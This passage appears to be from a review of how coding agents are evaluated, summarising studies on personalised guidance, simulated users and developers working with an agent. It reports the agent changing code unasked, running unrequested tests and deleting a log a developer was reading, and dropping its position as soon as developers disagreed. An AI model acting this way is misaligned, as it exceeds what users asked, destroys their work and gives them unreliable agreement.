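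Knowing a developer's habits may help a coding agent less than good general advice. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol written guidance based on a developer's past sessions, and its average score on that developer's other tasks rose from 65.3 to 67.6 out of 100. Guidance based on a different developer's sessions raised it to 67.8. Neither gain was statistically significant. Guidance drawn from all the developers raised the score to 68.4, a statistically significant gain.

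### When to use real users

Simulated users are suited to comparing many agents on the same requests, but only studies with real users can show whether people trust an agent, how much effort it takes to direct it, or what they would ask for in a situation that no recording contains. SWE-WhatIf also assumes that developers accepted everything they didn't object to, and its simulated user reads the output of every command, which a busy developer may only skim.

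Kumar and colleagues observed developers working with a coding agent, who solved 16 of 29 issues, excluding four they dropped for outside reasons. Developers who split an issue into steps and gave the agent one at a time succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Developers also succeeded more often when they told the agent things it couldn't learn from the issue or the code (14 of 22 issues, against 2 of 7). One, for example, explained that the project doesn't usually set an upper limit on a version number.

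The recordings also showed problems that a resolve rate doesn't measure. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts in which developers hadn't asked for any changes. In one case it ran tests that nobody had requested and deleted the log a developer was reading. Some developers lost confidence in the agent because it reversed its position as soon as they disagreed. It ended 62% of its replies by suggesting a next step, and developers followed only 7% of these suggestions.

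The developers chose their own approach, so the difference between 83% and 38% may partly reflect who they were or which issues they picked. Most had never used the tool, which ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. An evaluator could test whether working in steps still helps by assigning the approach at random and having maintainers judge the patches. The evaluator should also time the work instead of relying on the developers' own estimates, which were wrong in METR's first trial.
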